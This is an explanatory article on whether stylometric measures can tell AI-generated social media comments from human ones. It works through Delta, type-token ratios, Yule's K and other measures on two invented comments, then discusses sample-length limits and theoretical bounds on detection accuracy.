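# Stylometry as a test of whether AI-generated social media comments can still be told from human ones

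## Stylometry and the question it is asked about AI comments

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style. It counts features of a text that writers seldom think about, such as how often "of" or "upon" appears in every thousand words, mainly to decide who wrote it. The first attempts date from the nineteenth century, and until recently the candidates were always people. Since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, many researchers have used these counts to try to tell whether a text was written by a person or by a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one word after another. Social media comments are hard to test this way, but the answer matters there because a few operators can use large numbers of convincing generated comments to pass for a crowd.

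### Two classic cases

The most influential study in stylometry, *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (Mosteller and Wallace, 1963), counted words to try to determine who wrote twelve of the *Federalist* papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published these 77 newspaper essays anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to urge New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of them, but the twelve could be either Hamilton's or Madison's.

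Average sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, since it was 34.55 words in Hamilton's essays and 34.59 in Madison's. Words tied to a subject did not help either, because both men wrote "war" more often when the topic was armies. Function words did distinguish them. These are grammatical words such as "by", "to" and "upon", whose rates barely change with the topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in a thousand words, and Madison about once in six thousand.

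The method adds up small amounts of evidence from many words. If Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, the expected counts in a disputed essay of 2,000 words are 0.5 and 1. If "also" occurs four times, the Poisson distribution, the usual formula for rare events, gives a probability of 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison, so this word favours Madison by about ten to one. Mosteller and Wallace combined 30 words this way, with a second formula that lets a writer's rates vary from essay to essay, and the combined odds favoured Madison for all twelve disputed essays. The odds were weakest for No. 55, at about 80 to 1 after a reduction for known flaws. To their surprise, the most common function words contributed more evidence than the rarer words they had sought out for the contrast between the two writers.

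Mosteller and Wallace had plenty of text, 94,000 words by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison. In a simpler version of their analysis, they chose and weighted words using half of the essays of known authorship, then scored the other half. The gap between Hamilton and Madison shrank from 6.9 standard deviations in the first half to 4.5 in the second. Some loss was inevitable because words chosen for separating the authors in one sample tend to separate them less well in the next. Mosteller and Wallace also warned of a further "slump" when the new text is unlike the text used to set the weights.

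John Burrows's Delta, published in 2002, is a set procedure for making this sort of comparison with many candidates at once. Stamatatos (2008) describes it in *A Survey of Modern Authorship Attribution Methods*. The method takes the 150 most frequent words in the whole collection and calculates the average and standard deviation of each word's rate. It then expresses each text's rate for a word as a number of standard deviations above or below the average, so that very common words like "the" don't dominate. Delta is the average absolute difference between the unknown text's scores and a candidate's across all 150 words, and the candidate with the smallest Delta is the likeliest author. The method works very well on texts of at least 1,500 words. Below that, accuracy drops as texts get shorter, although the right author is usually still among the top five candidates.

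Stamatatos writes that courts accepted CUSUM, a technique from 1990, as expert evidence before researchers judged it generally unreliable. He says the main problem in those decades was that people tried methods on works whose true author was unknown, so no one could tell how often a method was right.

### From human candidates to human or machine

According to Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, attribution of this kind assumes that every person has a distinctive idiolect, their own version of the language, and that its features recur consistently enough across their texts to allow comparison. It is not obvious that either assumption holds for a program.

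Some researchers treat the machine as one more candidate author, as the review *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (2025) describes, while others ask only whether a human or a machine wrote the text. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) separates four problems, in rising order of difficulty: which human wrote a text, whether a model wrote it, which model wrote it, and whether a human and a model wrote it together. AI comments mostly raise the second problem.

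Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, compute 14 measures for each text, multiply each by a weight that the program learns from examples, add the products, and convert the sum into a probability that AI wrote the text. This kind of program is called a stylometric classifier. Mosteller and Wallace used a weighted sum of word rates in much the same way, but to distinguish between two human authors.

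The human side of the comparison is now everyone who posts, rather than a single author such as Madison, and these people share only the habits of the language and the platform. Models have no ego, according to Dietrich (2026) in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, but they do have stylistic regularities that come from training and may persist across very different prompts. Whether those regularities amount to one style or many determines what a classifier should learn. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports a consensus that no single "AI language" exists and that each model has something like an idiolect. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka (2026) found that when six models of 2026 answered the same prompts, their rates of contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to over 30,000 per million words. A classifier trained on a single model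 therefore learns that model's quirks, while training on several models mainly captures what they share.

A model's style is also less stable than a person's. Mosteller and Wallace could tell Hamilton and Madison apart in essays written across a quarter of a century, but a model's idiolect may change with each update, as an article in Scientific American points out, and a user can ask for a different style at any moment. People also adapt their writing to the occasion, but they remain the same writer. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) examines whether ChatGPT likewise has a stable idiolect that adapts to the type of text.

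How much AI text differs from human writing depends largely on how the developer trained the model and how the user runs it. A base model is trained only to continue text, so its output can resemble anything it was trained on. An instruction-tuned model, the kind behind nearly all public chatbots, is trained further to follow requests and give answers people prefer. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that instruction-tuned models differ from human writers more than base models do. Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of texts, such as a platform's own posts. Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how often a less likely next word is used, so text becomes less predictable as the temperature rises.

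### Why a comment is hard to test

The most obvious difficulty is that comments are short. At Hamilton's rate of three uses per thousand words, a 30-word comment would contain "upon" only about one time in twelve, and its absence from the others would be almost no evidence of whether he wrote them. In *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* (2017), Eder drew random samples of increasing size from 100 English novels by 33 authors. Accuracy was very poor for the shortest samples, sometimes without one correct guess, but for many novels it then rose steeply and levelled off somewhere below 2,000 words. Eder had earlier put the minimum at 5,000 words.

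Those figures come from picking one novelist out of 33, which takes more evidence than choosing between two labels, so a human-or-machine test may need much less text. Mikros also cites work on Greek Twitter data, in which short character sequences identified authors robustly even though the writing was brief and casual. Still, Stamatatos listed minimum text length as perhaps the most important open issue in the field, and no one has found a threshold that holds for every text.

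Informal writing also causes problems. Abbreviations and missing full stops lead to errors in software that divides text into sentences, which distorts any measure based on sentence length. Word counts treat a misspelling as a separate word. But misspellings may be useful clues, since errors can be personal traits, and character sequences handle them better than whole words do. For example, "simplistic" and "simpilstc" still share the strings "sim" and "imp". Emojis, links and mentions of other users ("@name") are not words, so an experimenter has to decide whether to count them. If only the human comments in a data set contain mentions, a classifier can score well by detecting the "@" sign without learning anything about style.

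A comment is also usually a reply, so it borrows its topic and often its vocabulary from the post above it. Mosteller and Wallace had the same problem with "war". Some replies, such as "this is so true", are so conventional that many people might have written them.

One partial remedy is to test a whole account instead of a single comment. Stamatatos notes that joining many short messages by the same author can give a more reliable profile, and fifty comments of 30 words make up the 1,500 words that Delta needs. This helps only if a single author, human or machine, wrote all the comments.

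### How to score a classifier

Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 comments, of which a program wrote 100, with these invented results:

| | Labelled machine | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right, here 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%. Recall is the share of machine comments that the classifier catches, 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of human comments that it wrongly labels as machine-written, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of "machine" labels that are right, 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, which is 0.71 here. It is low if either precision or recall is low.

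The 93.5% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that called every comment human would score 90%. Precision also depends on the share of comments that machines write. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision rises to 94% if machines write half of the comments and falls to 14% if they write one in a hundred, in which case most of the flagged comments were written by people. Experimenters often balance the two classes, as Shan and colleagues do, so their precision figures do not carry over to a platform where bots are rare.

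All these numbers also depend on the cut-off between the labels, whereas AUROC is unaffected by the cut-off or the mix of human and machine texts. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But a classifier with a respectable AUROC can still have poor recall at the very low false positive rates a platform would want before it removed anyone's comment.

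### Two ways for accuracy to fall

People who say that detection is getting worse can mean that existing classifiers do worse on comments by newer models, or that newer models write more like people. For example, a classifier trained on comments by a 2024 model might be right 95% of the time at first, but only 60% of the time two years later, on a sample made up half of human comments and half of comments by a new model. This is a transfer test, because the generator (the model that wrote the text) was absent from the training examples. A test on an unfamiliar kind of writing is also a transfer test. The drop in accuracy shows that the new model writes differently from the old one, but not whether it writes more like a person.

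To find out whether stylometry still works on a new model's comments, the classifier's owner has to train a fresh classifier on some of them and test it on others from the same model (a same-generator test). If the score returns to 95%, stylometry still works and the old classifier was out of date. If the score stays near 50%, the stylometric measures no longer separate the two kinds of text, so retraining on them will not help. A neural detector, a language model trained to label text directly, might still find a difference that the measures miss.

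Both results are limited as evidence. Retraining requires labelled text from the new generator, which a platform facing unknown bots may not have. A high score on text from the same generator can reflect the experiment more than the model, for example if every generated comment came from the same few prompts. Holding back part of the data, as Mosteller and Wallace did, corrects for words that seemed useful only in the first sample, but the drop in performance appears only on text of a new kind.

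The hypothesis under test concerns the more serious failure, in which better models write more varied text and the measures no longer detect it. Expert opinion partly supports this. Huang and colleagues think that advances in language models make the distinction increasingly difficult, and Mikros sees evidence of a narrowing gap, although he also finds that models have not entirely converged with human writers. The hypothesis holds only if the measures detect machine text by its lack of variety, and if added variety brings that text into the human range without carrying it past. Shan and colleagues found that machine text had a more varied vocabulary than human text, in which case still more variety would make it easier to detect.

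"Varied" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a single comment repeats few words, or that many comments from one model differ from one another. A model could match people in the first sense but not the second, for example if each comment had as rich a vocabulary as a human one and half of them opened the same way.

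## The measures and what happens to them in a short comment

Most stylometric measures are simple counts that a reader can work out by hand on a short text. The two comments below, invented for that purpose, reply to a post about a laptop that will not switch on. The casual comment imitates how a person might type, and the assistant comment imitates a chatbot's default style.

> Casual comment (invented): ok but my laptop did the same thing and it was just the battery. like the battery was dead dead. i got a cheap one online and it ran fine for two more years so maybe try that first lol

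> Assistant comment (invented): Great point! It's worth checking the battery before replacing the entire laptop. A new battery is often affordable, easy to install, and can extend the life of your device by several years. Have you tried running a battery health check?

Each has exactly 40 words, counting "It's" as one word and ignoring capital letters and punctuation. The words break down as follows:

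| | Words in total (N) | Different words (V) | Used once (V₁) | Used twice (V₂) | Used three times (V₃) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual comment | 40 | 33 | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| Assistant comment | 40 | 35 | 32 | 1 | 2 |

In the casual comment, "the" occurs three times, and "and", "it", "was", "battery" and "dead" occur twice each. In the assistant comment, "the" and "battery" occur three times and "a" twice.

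### Lexical richness

Lexical richness means how varied the vocabulary of a text is. The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}$$

The type-token ratio is 33/40 = 0.825 for the casual comment and 35/40 = 0.875 for the assistant comment, so the assistant comment is slightly more varied. These figures depend on the counting rules. The software that Shan and colleagues use counts punctuation marks as words and splits "It's" in two, which would give 0.81 and 0.85.

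Because the ratio changes with the length of the text, notes published by Covington Innovations call it "a badly conceived statistic". They recommend the moving-average type-token ratio, which Covington and McFall worked out in 2007. It takes the ratio for a fixed window of words, moves the window along by one word, and repeats until the end of the text. The score is the average over all the windows:

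$$\text{MATTR} = \frac{1}{N-W+1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-W+1}\frac{T_j}{W}$$

W is the window length in words, and Tⱼ is the number of different words in the window that starts at word j. The notes use 100-word windows, which are too long for a 40-word comment. A 20-word window fits in 21 positions and gives 0.84 for the casual comment and 0.96 for the assistant comment. The gap is wider than for the plain ratio because the repeated words in the casual comment are close together ("dead dead"), so more windows contain both occurrences.

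Other measures look at words used only once, which linguists call hapax legomena. A writer with a large vocabulary keeps bringing in words that never come back. Such words make up 27 of the 33 different words in the casual comment (82%) and 32 of the 35 in the assistant comment (91%). Honoré's R combines this share with the length of the text:

$$R = \frac{100 \ln N}{1 - V_1/V}$$

The result is about 2,029 for the casual comment and 4,304 for the assistant comment. The denominator depends only on how many words occur more than once, which is six in the casual comment and three in the assistant comment, so changing a single word can change R a lot. If the assistant comment ended "running the battery health check" instead of "running a battery health check", its R would rise to about 6,456. If no word occurs twice, as in "this is so true", the denominator is zero and R is undefined.

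Yule's K is a measure of repetition, so a higher value means a less varied vocabulary. With Vᵢ as the number of words that occur exactly i times,

$$K = 10{,}000 \times \frac{\sum_i i^2 V_i - N}{N^2}$$

K is very nearly 10,000 times the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same word. For the casual comment the sum is 27×1 + 5×4 + 1×9 = 56, so K is 10,000 × (56 − 40)/1,600 = 100. For the assistant comment it is 87.5. The casual comment has eight matching pairs (three from "the" and one from each of the five words used twice) and the assistant comment has seven, so the difference in K comes from a single pair.

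Word entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its uses over its vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Here p(w) is the share of the text that word w takes up. The result, in bits, is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions a good guesser would need to identify a word picked at random from the text. It is 4.95 bits for the casual comment and 5.03 for the assistant comment. Both are close to the maximum for a 40-word text, which is 5.32 bits when every word is different.

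K and entropy are closely related. Tanaka-Ishii and Aihara explain in *Computational Constancy Measures of Texts* that K essentially approximates the second-order Rényi entropy, a version of entropy that gives common words more weight. Zinin (2016) discusses eleven alternatives to the type-token ratio in *Vocabulary Richness of Early Chinese Texts*. Nearly all of them recombine the same few numbers in the table above, so they tend to share the ratio's weaknesses.

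### Repetition

Of the measures so far, only the moving average depends on word order. Measures of repeated word sequences do too. The simplest is the share of neighbouring word pairs that have already occurred in the text. The casual comment has 39 neighbouring pairs, of which "the battery" and "and it" come up a second time, so the share is 2/39, or 5%. The assistant comment has no repeated pair. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) extends the idea to sequences of many lengths and compares human texts with model texts of the same length.

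Burstiness, as Shan and colleagues define it, is the standard deviation of the word counts divided by their mean:

$$B = \frac{\sigma(f)}{\mu(f)}$$

Here f is the list of counts for each different word. A high B means that a few words account for most of the repetition. People who write about AI detection also use "burstiness" for variation between sentences, which is a different quantity. The 33 counts in the casual comment have a mean of 1.21 and a standard deviation of 0.48, so B is 0.39. For the assistant comment, B is 0.43.

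The casual comment is more repetitive by K, and the assistant comment is more uneven by burstiness. Both results are correct, because the casual comment spreads its repeats over six words while the assistant comment concentrates them in "the" and "battery". In a long text such a difference might reflect a habit, but here it is mostly because the assistant comment mentions the battery one more time.

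### Function words and Burrows's Delta

The basic measure for a function word is its relative frequency, the number of times it occurs divided by N. "The" makes up 3/40, or 7.5%, of both comments. Stylometrists call Delta's standardised rate a z-score. With f as the word's rate in a text, and μ and σ as its average and standard deviation in a reference collection,

$$z = \frac{f - \mu}{\sigma}$$

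Suppose that "the" averages 5% of the words in a collection of long texts, with a standard deviation of one percentage point between texts. (These figures are also invented.) Both comments then have a z-score of +2.5 for "the". One fewer "the" would lower the score to 0, and one more would raise it to +5. A z-score of +5 would be extremely unusual in a novel, but a comment this short reaches it with four uses of "the".

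For two texts A and B and n common words, Delta is then

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A) - z_i(B)\right| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\left|f_i(A) - f_i(B)\right|}{\sigma_i}$$

The second form holds because the average μ cancels out. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026) point out in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* that a word therefore counts for more the less its rate usually varies. They also split Delta into each word's contribution, so a reader can check which words produce the distance.

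Delta can be computed for the two comments from just five words, "the", "and", "a", "to" and "of", with an invented standard deviation of one percentage point for "the" and half a point for each of the others. The rate of "the" is the same in both comments, so it adds nothing. Each of the other four words occurs exactly once more in one comment than in the other. One occurrence in 40 words is 2.5 points, or five standard deviations, so Delta is (0 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5)/5 = 4. For two texts drawn at random from the reference collection, Delta would average about 1.1 if the rates follow a bell curve. The two comments therefore appear far more different than texts by two unrelated authors, because of one "and", one "a", one "to" and one "of".

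Researchers have proposed many variants of Delta. Cosine Delta, for example, compares the direction in which two texts depart from the average and ignores how far they depart. Pronin and Kazartsev note that no variant performs best on every collection of texts. None of them can make up for the missing counts in a short text, because they all start from the same word rates.

### Sentences, punctuation, emojis and word choice

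Sentence-length variation is the standard deviation of the number of words per sentence. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) found that sentence lengths varied more in human news writing than in text from six base models. The invented comments show the reverse. The casual comment has sentences of 14, 6 and 20 words, with a standard deviation of 5.7, and the assistant comment has sentences of 2, 10, 20 and 8 words, with a standard deviation of 6.5. Without its two-word sentence, "Great point!", the assistant comment's figure would drop to 5.2, below the casual comment's.

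Punctuation measures count marks per word or per character, either all together or by type. The casual comment has two full stops and no other marks. The assistant comment has six marks of four kinds, plus an apostrophe. Emojis can be counted this way too, but a single emoji amounts to 2.5% of a 40-word comment, and most comments have none, so it usually makes more sense to record only whether a comment contains one. Unlike function words, punctuation and emojis are features that writers notice, and anyone who runs a model can ask it to leave out the capitals and exclamation marks.

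Lexical density is the share of words that carry content. Shan and colleagues calculate it by removing a standard list of function words and counting what remains. This leaves 20 of the 40 words in the casual comment and 24 in the assistant comment. They also count words of more than six letters. The casual comment has two (both "battery") and the assistant comment has nine.

Together, the measures give this comparison:

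| Measure | Casual comment | Assistant comment |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | 0.825 | 0.875 |
| Moving-average ratio, 20-word window | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Share of different words used once | 82% | 91% |
| Honoré's R | 2,029 | 4,304 |
| Yule's K | 100 | 87.5 |
| Word entropy, in bits | 4.95 | 5.03 |
| Repeated word pairs | 5% | 0% |
| Burstiness | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length | 5.7 | 6.5 |
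| Punctuation marks, without apostrophes | 2 | 6 |
| Lexical density | 50% | 60% |
| Words of more than six letters | 5% | 22.5% |

Every row except one about order or layout is calculated from the same 40 words, so the twelve rows are not separate pieces of evidence. The first six all depend on how many words recur. The table shows how little data each number is based on, and the experiments address which measures are useful on machine text.

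### Chance in a short text

A word that makes up 5% of someone's writing appears 2.5 times on average in 50 words. The actual count varies from comment to comment even if the writer's habits never change. If each word is an independent draw, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where p is the true rate. With p = 0.05 and N = 50 this is 3.1 percentage points, more than half of the rate itself. About one 50-word comment in thirteen doesn't contain the word at all, and about one in ten contains it five times or more, which gives a measured rate of at least 10%. In 5,000 words the standard deviation is only 0.31 points. Chance variation shrinks with the square root of the length, so it takes 100 times as much text to make it ten times smaller.

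Differences between writers are often small, and chance variation in a short comment can hide them. If one person uses a word 5% of the time and another uses it 6% of the time, the chance variation in a 50-word comment is about three times as large as the gap between them. Reducing that variation to half a percentage point takes about 1,900 words.

Measured rates are less accurate for rarer words. When a word with a true rate of one in a thousand appears in a 50-word comment, its measured rate is at least 2%, twenty times the true rate. Mosteller and Wallace could use such words because they had essays of around 2,000 words and combined the evidence from thirty words. A short comment provides little evidence to combine. The casual comment has 33 different words, so even if all of them were on Delta's list of 150 common words, the other 117 would have a rate of zero. Most of those 117 would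 also have a rate of zero in any other comment.

The two invented comments differ in lexical density by 10 percentage points, but by the same arithmetic the chance variation in that difference is about 11 points. For K, if the number of matching pairs varies like a simple count of rare events, a comment with eight pairs has a standard deviation of about 2.8 pairs, or 35 points of K, which is nearly three times the gap between the comments. The exception is the share of long words, which differs by 17.5 points, a little over twice its chance variation of 7.5. But the comments were written to exaggerate the two styles, and a real pair would seldom differ so much.

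Measures based on sentences have even fewer observations. The standard deviation of sentence length comes from three numbers in the casual comment and four in the assistant comment. A one-sentence comment has no variation to measure, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

A classifier can still do better than any single measure by combining several weak signals. But it is limited to the information in the text, and it gains little from combining measures that all rise or fall with the same repeated word.

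### How length passes for style

Chance variation makes measures unreliable, but it does not push them in a particular direction. The effect of length on lexical richness does. Zechner (2023), in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, explains it simply: the more words a writer has already used, the more likely it is that the next one is a repeat. If each word w has a fixed probability p(w), the expected number of different words in a text of N words is

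$$E[V] = \sum_w \left[1 - (1 - p(w))^N\right]$$

Each word can add at most one to V, however often it occurs. A word with a rate of 5% has a 92% chance of appearing in the first 50 words. Once it has appeared, it adds nothing more to V, but every occurrence adds to N, about 250 times in a text of 5,000 words. The ratio V/N therefore falls as the text grows, even if the writer's vocabulary and habits stay the same.

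Joining the two invented comments shows how much length affects the type-token ratio. They share six words ("the", "battery", "laptop", "and", "a" and "years"), so the combined text has 62 different words out of 80, a ratio of 0.775. That is 0.05 below one comment's ratio and 0.10 below the other's, a drop at least as large as the 0.05 difference between them. If a model usually wrote 80-word replies and people wrote 40-word replies, the model's vocabulary would look poorer even if it were just as varied.

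Entropy, by contrast, rises with length. The combined text has 5.74 bits, compared with 4.95 and 5.03 for the separate comments, because the maximum possible entropy rises by one bit each time the length doubles. This gives a rough check on whether length explains a result. If one group of texts is only longer, it should have higher entropy and a lower type-token ratio. Shan and colleagues found that both were higher in machine text, which length alone would not produce.

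They also tested the effect of length. Their classifier was right 91.7% of the time with all 14 measures and 91.0% without the two length measures, word count and sentence count. They then sorted the texts into four groups by length and trained a separate classifier on each. Accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%, and the type-token ratio was the most useful measure in every group. These controls are persuasive for the kind of text they studied, but several of their prompts asked for 200 words or more, so even their shorter texts are mostly a poor guide to 40-word comments.

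Researchers have looked for a measure of richness that stays constant as a text grows. Yule's K comes close in theory. If words are independent draws, its expected value is 10,000 times the sum of the squared word probabilities, multiplied by (N − 1)/N, which hardly matters beyond a few dozen words. Words in real text are not independent, however. "Battery" occurs five times in the 80 words of the joined comments because of the topic, and K rises to 112.5, above its value for either comment alone.

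Zechner tested other measures on large collections of Swedish text, in samples from ten words to 500 million. These measures included Herdan's, log V divided by log N, and Guiraud's, V divided by the square root of N. A working measure must score a collection with a richer vocabulary above a poorer one, even when the scores come from samples of different sizes. None of the traditional measures did this reliably. Zechner paid little attention to samples below about 1,000 words, reasoning that few people would want to measure richness in such short texts.

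The ranking of the collections also depends on the length of the samples. In samples of 100 words, all the collections of novels ranked below most of the social media. In samples of 10,000 words, two of the four collections of novels ranked above all the social media except Twitter. Zechner suggests that richness in short samples may reflect complex sentences with few function words, while richness in long ones reflects variety of topic. If so, the type-token ratio measures different things in a comment and in a book, and no correction for length can make the two comparable.

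Zechner prefers to cut every text into pieces of the same size and average the ratios, with 10,000 words as a good size and 1,000 as the fallback for short texts. Samples of ten words gave little useful information. For comments, the practical options are to compare only texts of similar length or to cut them all to the length of the shortest, though cutting discards text that was already scarce.

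Another measure, MTLD, is the average number of words a text takes to bring its running type-token ratio down to 0.72. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites Zenker and Kyle's finding that MTLD works reliably on texts of only 50 words. But the ratio doesn't fall to 0.72 in either invented comment, so their scores, 64 and 90, are extrapolated from the words repeated in each. A score that is stable across text lengths can still be of little use for telling writers apart.

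Measures of vocabulary richness have a poor record of identifying authors, even in long texts. *Vocabulary Richness and Authorship Reconsidered* describes tests on 47 texts by 35 authors and 55 texts by 36 authors. Richness measures correctly grouped fewer than half of the texts by authors who had more than one. In a smaller collection, a method that used text length as one of its variables beat the best richness measures, although those measures were meant to remove the effect of length. Telling human from machine is an easier task, but these results are a reason to doubt that a person's lexical richness is a stable trait.

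### How much text attribution needs

Maciej Eder has run the most systematic experiments on minimum length. *Does Size Matter?* (Eder, 2010) used Delta to guess the authors of novels, poetry and non-fiction prose in several languages from samples of 500 to 20,000 words. For 63 English novels, accuracy rose quickly with sample length and then levelled off. Samples shorter than 5,000 words gave poor results, and those below 3,000 were "simply disastrous". Most other collections needed 5,000 to 10,000 words, but English and Latin poetry needed only about 3,500 and Latin prose about 2,500.

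In the main version of the experiment, each sample consisted of single words picked at random from the whole text. When Eder used continuous passages instead, accuracy was lower in every collection and varied more. Neighbouring words share a topic and a scene, so a passage contains less independent information than its length suggests. The formula for chance variation above assumes independent words, so it understates the variation in a real comment, which is one continuous passage.

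Eder also built 8,192-word samples from chunks of between two and 4,096 words. Chunk size made little difference, which is encouraging for pooling several comments by one author. But those chunks came from long works. Eder warned that very short poems are a special case because their language is unusually compressed, and comments may also differ in style from fragments of longer writing.

Eder (2015), in *Does size matter?*, tried two other classification methods and replaced common words with sequences of three or four characters or with sequences of grammatical categories. Some combinations were much more accurate overall than others, but all needed about the same amount of text for a reliable result.

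The later study of 100 English novels brought the figure below 2,000 words for many texts, but this is less of a reversal than it seems. Eder tested each novel separately instead of averaging over a collection. Henry James's *The Ambassadors* was easy to attribute from a short sample. John Galsworthy's *Saint's Progress* never reached a stable level of accuracy, and the method got Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* wrong at every length. Nobody can tell in advance which of these cases a text of unknown authorship will be. Eder suggests drawing many samples from the disputed text and checking whether they all point to the same author. The wrong answers for *Catriona* were inconsistent, which would have served as a warning. A 40-word comment is too short to draw repeated samples from.

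Other practitioners accept shorter texts. In *Question on sample size*, a mailing-list discussion started by Evans (2018), the stylometrist David Hoover reported good results on texts of 500 words and even fewer, but gave the rule of thumb that results weaken as samples shrink. He also said that his own attempts almost always attributed the disputed *Federalist* No. 55 to Hamilton. Mosteller and Wallace attributed it to Madison, though with their weakest odds, so methods can still disagree on a text of about 2,000 words by one of two well-documented candidates.

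Evidence on tweets is thinner, and much of it concerns character sequences, as in the Greek Twitter work that Mikros cites. Character sequences work better on short texts partly because there are more of them to count. The casual comment has 40 words but 184 characters, including spaces and full stops, and so 182 overlapping three-character strings. These strings are far from independent, since each shares two characters with the next, but they also pick up word endings and punctuation, which whole-word counts miss.

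Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023), in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, note that neural detectors become less accurate as their input gets shorter. Their measures include the moving-average type-token ratio, a readability score, the mean and standard deviation of sentence length, and counts of punctuation marks such as "@" and "#". They calculate these for single tweets and for groups of 5, 10 and 20 tweets joined together. In a single tweet of one sentence, the number of sentences is always one and the standard deviation of sentence length is always zero, whether a person or a model wrote it.

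## How far two kinds of writing can be told apart in principle

A program that only counts words may miss something that a better method would find in the same 40-word comment. But every method's accuracy is limited by how much human and model writing overlap.

### Total variation distance

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) uses two imaginary lotteries over all possible texts to describe the limit on telling human and AI writing apart. One draws each text as often as people write it, and the other as often as a model does. An ideal detector is given one text and the exact odds in both lotteries, and has to pick the lottery the text came from.

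Suppose that a post can only ever attract four replies, with these invented odds:

| Reply | Share of human replies | Share of machine replies | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "this" | 40% | 10% | 30 |
| "lol same" | 30% | 10% | 20 |
| "So true!" | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| "Great point!" | 10% | 50% | 40 |

Total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the gaps, here 50 points, or 0.5. With H for the human lottery and M for the machine one,

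$$\text{TV}(H,M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|P_H(x) - P_M(x)\right|$$

The distance is also the largest difference in how often the two sources write any group of texts. Replies with an exclamation mark make up 80% of the model's output and 30% of people's, a gap of 50 points, and no other grouping of the four replies gives a larger one. A distance of 0 means both sources write every text equally often, and a distance of 1 means they have no text in common.

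The ideal detector picks whichever source writes the text more often. It labels "this" and "lol same" human and the other two machine, which is right for 70% of human replies and 80% of machine replies, or 75% on a balanced set. In general,

$$\text{best accuracy on a balanced set} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

The best possible detector assigns each text to the source more likely to produce it. The larger of the two probabilities equals their average plus half the gap between them. Summed over all texts, the averages come to 1 and the half-gaps come to the total variation distance (TV) between the sources. Each source supplies half of the set, so the best possible accuracy is half that total, or (1 + TV)/2. Perfect accuracy would need a TV of 1, which comments can't reach as long as people and models both sometimes write "this is so true".

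Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a similar limit for AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

At any cut-off, recall can exceed the false positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of human and machine texts. A distance of 0.2 limits AUROC to 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a distance of at least 0.55. Catching 90% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 1% requires at least 0.89. Even the ideal detector may not reach the AUROC limit for a given distance. For the four replies, the limit is 0.875, while the ideal detector's AUROC is 0.79.

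### The argument that better models become undetectable

Sadasivan and colleagues conclude that detection will get harder. If more advanced models imitate people more closely, the distance between human and AI text shrinks and the highest possible AUROC falls towards 0.5. They call the shrinking distance an assumption and support it with an experiment on artificial data and estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model that only continues text.

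Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, makes the stronger claim that training leads there by design. A language model learns by raising the probability it gives to human text. That is equivalent to reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts human text than a perfect model would. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance:

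$$\text{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}}$$

As the divergence approaches zero, so does the distance, and the best possible accuracy approaches 50%.

Short texts are harder to tell apart because the divergence of a text is the sum of the divergences at each word. Suppose a model's writing diverges from human writing by 0.01 per word. For a 40-word comment the total is 0.4, so by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance is at most 0.45 and the best possible accuracy is at most 72%. For a 400-word essay the total is 4, and the inequality no longer limits accuracy.

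The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumes that a "better" model is one that writes more like humans. Developers aim to minimise the divergence from human text only while training a base model. In the instruction tuning that follows, nobody rates answers by how closely they resemble human comments, and Reinhart and colleagues found that the tuned models end up further from human writers.

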